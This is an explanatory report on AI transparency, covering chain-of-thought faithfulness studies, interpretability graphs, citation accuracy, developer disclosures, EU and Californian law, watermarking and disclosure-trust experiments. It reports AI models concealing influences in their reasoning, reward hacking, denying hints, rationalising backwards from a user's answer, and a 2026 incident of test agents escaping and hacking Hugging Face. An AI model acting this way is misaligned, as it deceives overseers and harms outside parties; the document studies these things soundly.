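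Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so readers can't treat length as a sign of candour. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates a little before the gains levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

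Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of those. Rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost double its earlier result. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since 2025, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

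The choice of judge makes a large difference. In Young's main analysis, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each chain of thought and decided whether it depended on the hint. A second procedure first searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three other models judged only the cases without a match.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
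|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that reasoning is least likely to disclose social pressure, such as an expert's view. That holds for the main judge, but under the second procedure, a keyword search, the expert's view has the highest disclosure rate. The keyword search counts reasoning that mentions the expert in passing and then argues for the expert's answer on other grounds, which the main judge should not count. Studies of this kind agree that reasoning often omits an influence that mattered, but how often this happens is much less certain.

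In real use, information from outside the question can also influence a model's answer, since chatbots can now read a user's emails and files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 open-weight models disclosed such influences in their reasoning. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's political leaning appeared either in the user's own message or in material fetched by a software tool. It was either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw items such as emails and browsing history. When the answer followed the user's leaning, a judge model checked whether the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user.

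For all 15 models, the reasoning stated this less often when the information came from a tool rather than a message, and less often when the model had to infer the leaning. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Poor comprehension does not explain it, because the 11 models that Gema and colleagues checked separately all identified the leaning correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. A user could therefore receive a politically slanted answer and find no mention of the slant in the chain of thought.

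People who read only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had swayed an open-weight model. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in another 11.8 per cent it acknowledged the hint in neither. Models almost never acknowledged the hint in the answer alone. The size of the gap varies widely between models. In a keyword count by Young, 93 per cent of the relevant reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint, and none of its answers did. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 99.3 and 79.9 per cent. Young describes such gaps as suppression, but his prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to mention the hint. Asking models directly for their reasons might reveal more, but *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*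 describes models that denied seeing a hint in a question while their answers followed one.

### What an unmentioned hint proves

Some researchers think the hint test sets the wrong standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The argument has some merit, because a student who overhears the answer to a problem may still work through it properly, even if the answer steered the work. Reasoning that leaves out an influence is incomplete, which is a less serious fault than being invented. But the applicant may want to contest exactly the part that was left out.

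The test may also be too easy. A model can copy a letter from a hint without writing out any reasoning, but it may be unable to finish a long calculation without writing down the steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Rates from multiple-choice questions may therefore understate how much a chain of thought reveals about harder work. However, a long chain does not prove that the model needed it. The same paper cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing out reasoning well after they have settled on an answer.

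In another test, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' chains of thought short, reworded them or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answer changed. If inserting an error into a step doesn't change the answer, that step probably had little effect on it. The results varied greatly by task. A model could pass this test and fail the hint test, or the reverse, because the hint test detects influences on the answer that the written steps leave out.

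People monitor AI systems partly by reviewing their reasoning text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Looking inside the model

While a model processes text, each of its internal units, called neurons, takes on a numerical value. Examining the neurons one by one explains little, because a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. A likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

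A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to describe this activity in more readable terms. It converts the neuron values x into a much longer list of "features" f, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises poor copies, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Because the network must make do with a few features at a time, many of them come to stand for something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it.

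Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It imitates what the neurons compute, so researchers can follow how one feature influences another. They map these influences for a single prompt in an attribution graph, where the points are features and the arrows show which features strengthen or weaken others on the way to the answer. They then remove the minor points and group similar ones by hand.

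For 36 + 59, the graph had two parallel routes. One added something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other found only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

A graph like this is a hypothesis about the model, since it describes the imitation. To test it, researchers suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The "6 plus 9" feature also became active when the model was completing an academic reference, where the year depended on adding a volume number ending in 6 to a year ending in 9. The model predicted 1995, but when the researchers substituted a "9 plus 9" feature, it predicted 1998.

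The same technique can show how a misleading chain of thought arises. In another prompt, the model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the user's answer by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. The graph showed the step where the hint entered the calculation, while a hint test would have shown only that the hint changed the answer and that the model didn't mention it.

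Such analyses cover a small part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues reported in March 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cases they published are successes, and in the cosine example they knew roughly what to look for. The method also does not explain attention, the part of a model that moves information between words, so the cosine graph could not show why the model attended to the user's answer. These findings all come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from 2024.

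For now this work serves specialists. Lindsey and colleagues published their graphs in an interactive form, but they describe the interface as fairly complex and slow to learn. Making a graph also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which for a commercial chatbot usually means working for the company or having its permission. The simplified diagrams are easy to read because the researchers decided which features to group, what to call them and what to leave out. If the applicant saw such a diagram of the advice she received, she would be relying on the judgement of whoever drew it.

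### Checking the source instead

Many chatbots now search the web and attach links to what they write, so readers can check a claim without relying on the model's reasons. If the chatbot tells the applicant that banks rarely reverse refusals and links to a page of complaint statistics, she can open the page and see whether the statistics support the claim. This takes some time but no technical knowledge. However, a link can lead to a page on the right subject that does not support the sentence it follows.

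*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the citations in research reports that 14 models wrote in response to 130 questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to relevant pages. The cited pages supported the claims only 39 to 77 per cent of the time.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
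|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Onweller and colleagues found that citations got worse when models could do more research. When they raised the limit on search tool uses from 2 to 150, the cited pages' support for the claims fell from 80 to 58 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 17 per cent with GPT-5.4, though the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. In this test, references deserved the least confidence in long, heavily referenced reports, even though such reports look well researched.

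The scoring was strict. A language model judged the claims, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions, and counted uncertain cases as failures. It also treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for every earlier sentence that had no link of its own. Much human writing would score badly under that rule. But the rules were the same for short and long searches, so they do not easily explain the fall.

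Scores are higher in other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 100 advanced research tasks in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. In a 2026 benchmark built from questions people had asked the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. The two benchmarks used different questions and scoring, so the lower score does not show that citations got worse in a year.

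In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran 1,000 of the users' prompts on recent models from the same companies. They counted every claim in the answers, including those with no link, and found that the links directly after a claim supported 30 to 46 per cent of all claims. Many other claims were supported by a link elsewhere in the answer or by a page that the search had found but the answer did not cite. A careful reader who opened the nearest link could therefore reject a well-founded claim.

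Amani and colleagues found that at least 15 to 20 per cent of chatbots' claims had no support in any page the search returned or the answer cited. These claims were also the least accurate, averaging 2.84 on a five-point scale for ChatGPT, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent link supported. Invented links, the best-known fault of chatbot references, accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent.

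Perfect citations could confirm each statement in the chatbot's advice, but they would not show the applicant why it advised against an appeal or what it left out. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 pages per question, and its answers cited about four. The applicant would have no way of knowing whether one of the uncited pages explained how to win an appeal.

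## What developers publish about their models

The chatbot that advised the applicant not to appeal probably runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many products use. Explanations and citations cover one answer at a time. To judge whether the model deserves trust in general, people need to know what data it was trained on, how it performed in tests and what its developer does when it fails. Developers hold nearly all of this information and publish some of it.

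### From datasheets to safety frameworks

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modeled on the sheets that describe an electronic component's characteristics and recommended uses. The people who assemble a dataset write down why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses suit it. A datasheet for the bank's loan records might show that they include few self-employed people, an early warning that the model could score them badly. Outsiders need access to the data to check a datasheet.

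In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers release a model card with each model, a short document covering its intended uses, the data behind it, its known limits and its performance for different groups of people. The breakdown by group would show, for example, whether a model works well for salaried applicants and poorly for everyone else. Anyone who can run the model on the same test data can check the results. An analysis of 32,111 model cards, cited in Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), found that developers fill in the template unevenly.

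A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests, limits and safeguards. It usually covers more than a model card, including the filters and rules around the model, and developers can add to it after release. OpenAI, for example, published an addendum to the card for GPT-5 about sensitive conversations. In California, the law now sets a minimum for what a large developer must publish with a powerful new model. As the law firm O'Melveny summarises it, a 2026 release needs a report with at least these contents:

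- a way for people to contact the developer
- information about the model's capabilities
- its intended uses and any restrictions on them
- a summary of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks.

The developer writes the model card and usually designs and runs most of the tests, though outside evaluators sometimes take part. Readers can repeat a test only if the developer releases its code and prompts. Cards also tend to leave out some basic facts. A 2025 assessment of OpenAI's o3 gave the company 80 per cent of the available points for information about safeguards and 60 per cent for risks, but none for the model's size and design, the computing power used to develop it or the properties of its training data.

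Developers also leave out information about models they use internally, sometimes to do AI research. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. Some of this could go into system cards and some into private reports to regulators.

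A safety framework contains promises about future models, whereas datasheets and cards describe things that already exist. The developer sets out which capabilities it would consider dangerous, which tests would show that a model has them, and how it would respond, such as by delaying a release. Twelve developers have published frameworks since an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

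Outsiders can compare a framework with what the company later does, but companies also rewrite their frameworks. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions and looked for important changes, such as a higher threshold or a "must" that became a "may". Zhu then checked whether readers could learn of each change, and its direction, from the company's own account of the revision. In 64 per cent of cases they could not, or 30 per cent if a vague mention counts as disclosure.

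Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to announce 70 per cent of these clearly, against 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened one. The three-quarters figure may be somewhat high, because a commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weakened. A language model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Weakening a commitment can be a sensible correction, but outsiders can hardly debate a change they don't know about.

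Companies could easily show readers what changes in each policy revision. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its policy since version 2.2. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu also found that companies had altered the text of nine files but kept the same web address or version label, so two people could have different documents with the same name.

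### How the Transparency Index scores companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tries to measure how much developers disclose overall. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The indicators range from what goes into building a model to the effects of its use.

| Stage | Indicators | Average score | Example |
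|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model | 34 | 9.2 | How much energy did the final training run use? |
| The model itself | 30 | 13.8 | Do the test questions overlap with the training data? |
| Use and effects | 36 | 17.8 | How often does the company enforce its usage rules? |

Scoring took most of 2025 and had three main steps.

1. The team asked 23 developers to report on their flagship models. Seven did so. The team compiled reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent.
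2. Two team members scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.
3. Each company received its scores and had a week to start contesting them or to supply more information. These exchanges raised scores by 9.7 points on average.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The 2025 edition, published that December, was still the latest in early December 2026.

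These falls reflect changes in the test as well as in companies' behaviour. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were entirely new. Some also became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the Index and scored poorly. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49.

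According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30 per cent in 2025. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but left the work to the Index team in 2025, which may account for part of its fall in score. Meta wrote its own report both times, so its fall must come from the new indicators, greater secrecy or both. Some companies clearly did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

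Companies are most open when it helps them sell. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. Only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, although a model trained on the questions can score well without being able to do the task.

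A high score means that a company has published a lot about its model, not that the model is good. IBM could score 95 with a model that gave bad advice if it disclosed enough about it. The scorers also depend largely on what companies choose to tell them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) proposes an automated alternative that scores public documentation for hundreds of models without the developers' help. This would cover far more of the market, but it would still measure whether the documents are complete, not whether they are accurate.

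### The European duties

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models (the Act's term for foundation models) four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about their models to companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Only the summary has to be public. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and penalties became possible a year later.

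A code of practice written by 13 independent experts gives developers one way to show that they comply. By the end of 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the Index had signed it in full and xAI had signed part of it. Signatories whose models could pose large-scale risks must also send their safety frameworks, and every update, to the EU's AI Office. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing their documentation.

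The first evidence of the code's effect is modest. Signatories scored 11 points higher in the 2025 Index than other companies, but Wan and colleagues doubt that the code influenced the scores, because it came out while they were already collecting data. Companies that are already open may also be more willing to sign. Mistral, the only EU company in the Index, signed the full code and scored 18. The clearest sign of influence is that Google added harmful manipulation, a risk listed in the code, to its safety framework.

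Much will depend on how detailed the training-data summaries are, and the first documents published under a similar Californian law, AB 2013, give reason for caution. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes several of these documents. OpenAI's was short and contained statements such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. A novelist checking whether her book was in the training data would learn almost nothing from either.

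### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires more public disclosure about safety than the EU does. Besides the reports on new models, large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish the new version within 30 days of any material change. They must justify the change but don't have to list what they changed. Zhu argues that this is the wrong way round, since a company can give a good reason for a revision without revealing which promises it dropped.

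Developers must report some information to the state rather than the public. They must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt, according to the National Law Review. Large developers also send the office regular assessments of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than voluntary publication does, because it involves a body that can demand answers and impose consequences.

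The first year of SB 53, California's AI safety law, brought accusations that large developers were not complying. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to follow a safety plan of its own choosing and communicate honestly about it. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the same group had accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. The Midas Project could make these accusations only because OpenAI had put its commitments in writing.

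In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The following month, OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

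California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state alleges the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, even an attorney general with subpoenas had trouble getting much beyond what OpenAI had already chosen to publish.

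New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. All three could be short-lived, because a draft US Senate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

### Reasons for secrecy

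Developers' most common reason for secrecy is competition. A company that has spent billions on data and computing does not want rivals to learn how it used them. In a legal challenge involving xAI, the argument against AB 2013 was that disclosure would give competitors a "roadmap" to its training methods. IBM, by contrast, earned all 34 points for disclosures about how it built its model, and put the cost at about $10 million. IBM sells to businesses that ask for such information, and a rival would learn less from a $10 million model than from one at the frontier. Wan and colleagues found that the companies thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about it.

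Competition is a better reason for withholding some facts than others. The exact mixture of training data may be valuable to a rival, whereas knowing the carbon emissions from training hardly helps anyone copy a model. A company also loses less by disclosing something if the law requires its rivals to disclose it too.

Security is a strong reason for keeping some details secret. A precise account of how a company guards its models could help someone steal them, and the full results of a test for weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. But companies can often describe their precautions in general terms without weakening them. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding information on other indicators.

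Privacy limits what developers can release about training data and conversations, since both can contain personal details. But privacy does not explain why eight companies disclosed nothing about the size, languages or subjects of their training data, because this information does not identify anyone. Developers can also publish usage figures safely. Anthropic has reported what people use its chatbot for, based on a million conversations, without publishing the conversations.

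Fear of lawsuits may be a bigger reason for developers' secrecy than they admit. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for copying their work, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of training data could help the next claimant, and a published risk assessment could help someone the model later harmed. Companies' lawyers therefore have good reason to advise silence, but that doesn't justify it to the public, because the people who might sue are often the ones who most need the information. The legal risk also makes companies unlikely to become much more open voluntarily.

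SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains. An investigator could later check whether a company had hidden a trade secret or an embarrassing test result, but ordinary readers have to rely on someone making that check.

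### Writing for a particular reader

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that, when deciding what to publish, companies should begin with the decisions their readers need to make. Investors decide where to invest, governments what to regulate, and civil society groups what to campaign about. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to most investors or policymakers. A single long document for all these readers is likely to serve most of them badly.

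Allison-Hope and Wallace take their test from financial reporting, where information is "material" if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decisions. By this standard, a company should describe its main risks and name the person responsible for them before it lists its safety programmes. Both have a stake in the subject. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include the organisation. Their test would still improve many system cards.

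They also want companies to report on a regular schedule, covering standard topics and using the same methods each year. Some companies already answer the same set of questions in reports under a G7 scheme, and some governments list the algorithms they use in public registers, but system cards have no shared format. Wan and colleagues found that developers often describe capabilities, risks and safeguards in different ways. A bank choosing between two chatbots for its customers may therefore find that one developer reports how often its model gives wrong financial advice, while the other reports how well its model does at mathematics.

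## Telling people that AI was used

System cards and safety frameworks describe models, but they don't help people recognize when AI was used to make a photograph, a news article or a letter from their bank. Companies and publishers can disclose this with a notice, a visible label, signed data attached to the file or a watermark inside the content. Laws in the European Union and China now require some of these methods. In experiments, however, researchers have found that people tend to trust someone less after that person discloses using AI, which challenges the expectation that openness builds trust.

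### Notices, labels and hidden marks

A bank can put a line at the top of its chat window telling customers that they are talking to a machine. Publishers can label content in the same way, for instance with an icon in the corner of a video or a sentence above an article. Both are only statements by whoever publishes the material, and readers cannot check them. Dishonest publishers leave them out, so a missing label is no evidence that a person made something. Labels are also easily lost when someone crops a video or pastes a chatbot's answer into an email.

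Signed provenance data are harder to fake. Under C2PA, a voluntary industry standard, a camera or image generator attaches a record to the file that names the tool and lists later edits. The tool computes a short fingerprint of the picture and the record, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has since altered the picture or the record. A valid signature shows who signed the record, but not whether the record was true when it was signed or whether a genuine photograph matches its caption. The record is also stored separately from the image itself, so a screenshot does not include it, and many systems that compress or convert files remove it.

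A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it is a pattern of changes too small to see, which a detector may still find after someone has removed the attached data. Google's version is called SynthID, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among the company's partners in this work. Cropping, resizing and format conversion can damage a watermark.

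Text is the hardest case. In one common method, the model follows a secret rule that splits its vocabulary into two halves before each word, with a new split every time, and it leans towards words from the favoured half. A person who doesn't know the rule will land in the favoured half about 50 per cent of the time. The detector counts the favoured words, g, in a passage of n words and calculates

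$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

which measures how far the count lies above what chance would produce. Suppose marked text uses favoured words 70 per cent of the time. In a 20-word message that means 14 words and a z of 1.8, and about one unmarked message in 17 would score at least as high. In a 200-word letter it means 140 words and a z of 5.7, which chance would produce less than once in ten million letters. If someone rewrites the letter in their own words, the share drifts back towards half and the mark fades.

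A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's tool helped produce the content, but it doesn't show how much the tool contributed. Failing to find one proves little, because the content may come from a model that adds no watermark or from a company whose detector nobody tried.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) describes these duties:

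- Companies that make chatbots and similar systems must design them to tell people that they are dealing with AI.
- Companies that make generative AI must add machine-readable marks to its output, so that others can detect it.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes must say so. The same goes for AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or it is under editorial control.
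- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or to sort people by biometric features must inform those people.

According to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, people don't have to be told they are talking to a chatbot when that is obvious from the circumstances. Generative systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

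The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers a voluntary way to show compliance. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) reports that its drafters found no single technique good enough for content that might circulate online. Companies that sign the code should therefore use both digitally signed metadata and a watermark on most content. Plain text needs only one mark because it cannot carry metadata. Companies must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally for free, but they may restrict text detectors to verified experts because the results are less reliable. They have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with those of other companies. Until then, someone checking a suspicious picture may have to try several detectors.

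The code supplies a free icon showing the letters "AI" for use in visible labels. Long videos should repeat the label at intervals for people who see only a clip. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the code by 18 November 2026. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and Midjourney, which shared the lowest score in the 2025 Transparency Index, are not on the list.

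Article 50 would give only limited help to the woman whose bank refused her a loan. The bank's chatbot has to identify itself as AI, but the bank need not say that AI drafted a letter to her, because a letter to one customer is not text that informs the public. None of these duties covers a credit score. The exception for editorial control is also wide. A newspaper can publish an article written almost entirely by AI without labeling it if an editor reviewed it and the paper takes responsibility for it.

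China's rules place more of the burden on the platforms that distribute content. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and they took effect that September. Companies that generate content must put a hidden label in the file's metadata, and must add a visible or audible one where the content could mislead the public. Platforms then check uploaded files for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell users that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares AI use, they tell users that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither but they detect other traces of AI, they label the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The "suspected" label catches some AI content that nobody declared, but platforms may also apply it to real photographs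 by mistake.

### The price of admitting it

*The transparency dilemma*, which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published in 2025, reports 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), more than 5,000 people took part. They judged supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds, on tasks ranging from communication to data analysis and art. In every experiment, people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 per cent less.

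Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked the result. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though it fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. The largest drop came when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector.

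Schilke and Reimann explain the effect in terms of legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper in its setting. People expect a professor to read essays and a manager to write her own letters, and using AI departs from these expectations. They tested this explanation in three of their 13 experiments, and the results supported it.

In the main experiment in Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), 94 people imagined working for a warehouse company and read a letter in which its managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw an ordinary loading symbol and no mention of AI. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it. Those who saw the disclosure also found his way of working less typical and thought he was less committed to his job and less authentic. Schilke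 and Reimann think that people first sense something unusual and then judge him more harshly because of it. Their experiment can't confirm that order, because they measured these impressions without varying them separately.

They also asked 130 people about an acquaintance in human resources who mentions that she screens job applicants with ChatGPT. Of these, 76 had concerns about whether this was appropriate. One said she was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology", and another complained that she was not paying attention to all the candidates herself. These objections are to her use of ChatGPT, and they would apply just as much if she had not mentioned it.

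The results give people a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose that admitting it reduces a client's trust in a designer by 20 per cent, and that being exposed would reduce it by 30 per cent (an invented figure). If she cares only about trust, she does better to hide it unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. For a few paragraphs of text, the chance is probably far lower. Schilke and Reimann therefore want any compulsory disclosure to be firmly enforced, since otherwise only honest people would lose trust. Better watermarks and open detectors would help by making exposure more likely.

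### How much detail to give

News organisations have to decide whether to disclose their use of AI and what to say about it. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, recruited 40 people around a research campus and showed them short articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles without a notice. In two further sessions, one group saw a single line about AI use above each article, and the other saw a paragraph that described the tasks AI had done and the human editors' review, and gave an address for reporting errors.

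After each article, participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was. They could also spend a token to see its source, and believed their tokens were limited. At the end of each session, they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

| | No notice | One line | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
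| Articles whose source readers checked | 30.9% | 41.5% | 45.9% |
| Sessions after which readers would subscribe | 50.0% | 43.8% | 27.8% |

The detailed notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles but did not change trust in political ones, although some earlier studies had found political news more sensitive. The fall in subscriptions narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant for articles that AI had largely written. Yet 22 of the 34 people in the analysis preferred the detailed notice, and 11 preferred the one-line version. Many wanted a short notice that they could expand for more detail.

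This study is small, and fewer than 20 people saw each kind of notice. Prajod and colleagues excluded six participants who missed a notice in at least one session despite instructions to read it. Outside a laboratory, the share of readers who miss it is surely higher. The two notices also differed in content as well as length. For lightly edited articles, the single line referred to "an extra layer to the editing process", while the paragraph mentioned structuring, language and suggestions for checking facts. Readers who saw the paragraph may have trusted the articles less because they learned that AI had done more.

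Prajod and colleagues suggest that news organisations could favour short notices, since these did not lower trust. This advice is sensible for an outlet that wants subscribers but less good for readers. One participant doubted that her mother would understand what the short notice meant, and a notice that readers don't understand can easily leave their trust intact. The detailed notice at least gave readers information they could act on.

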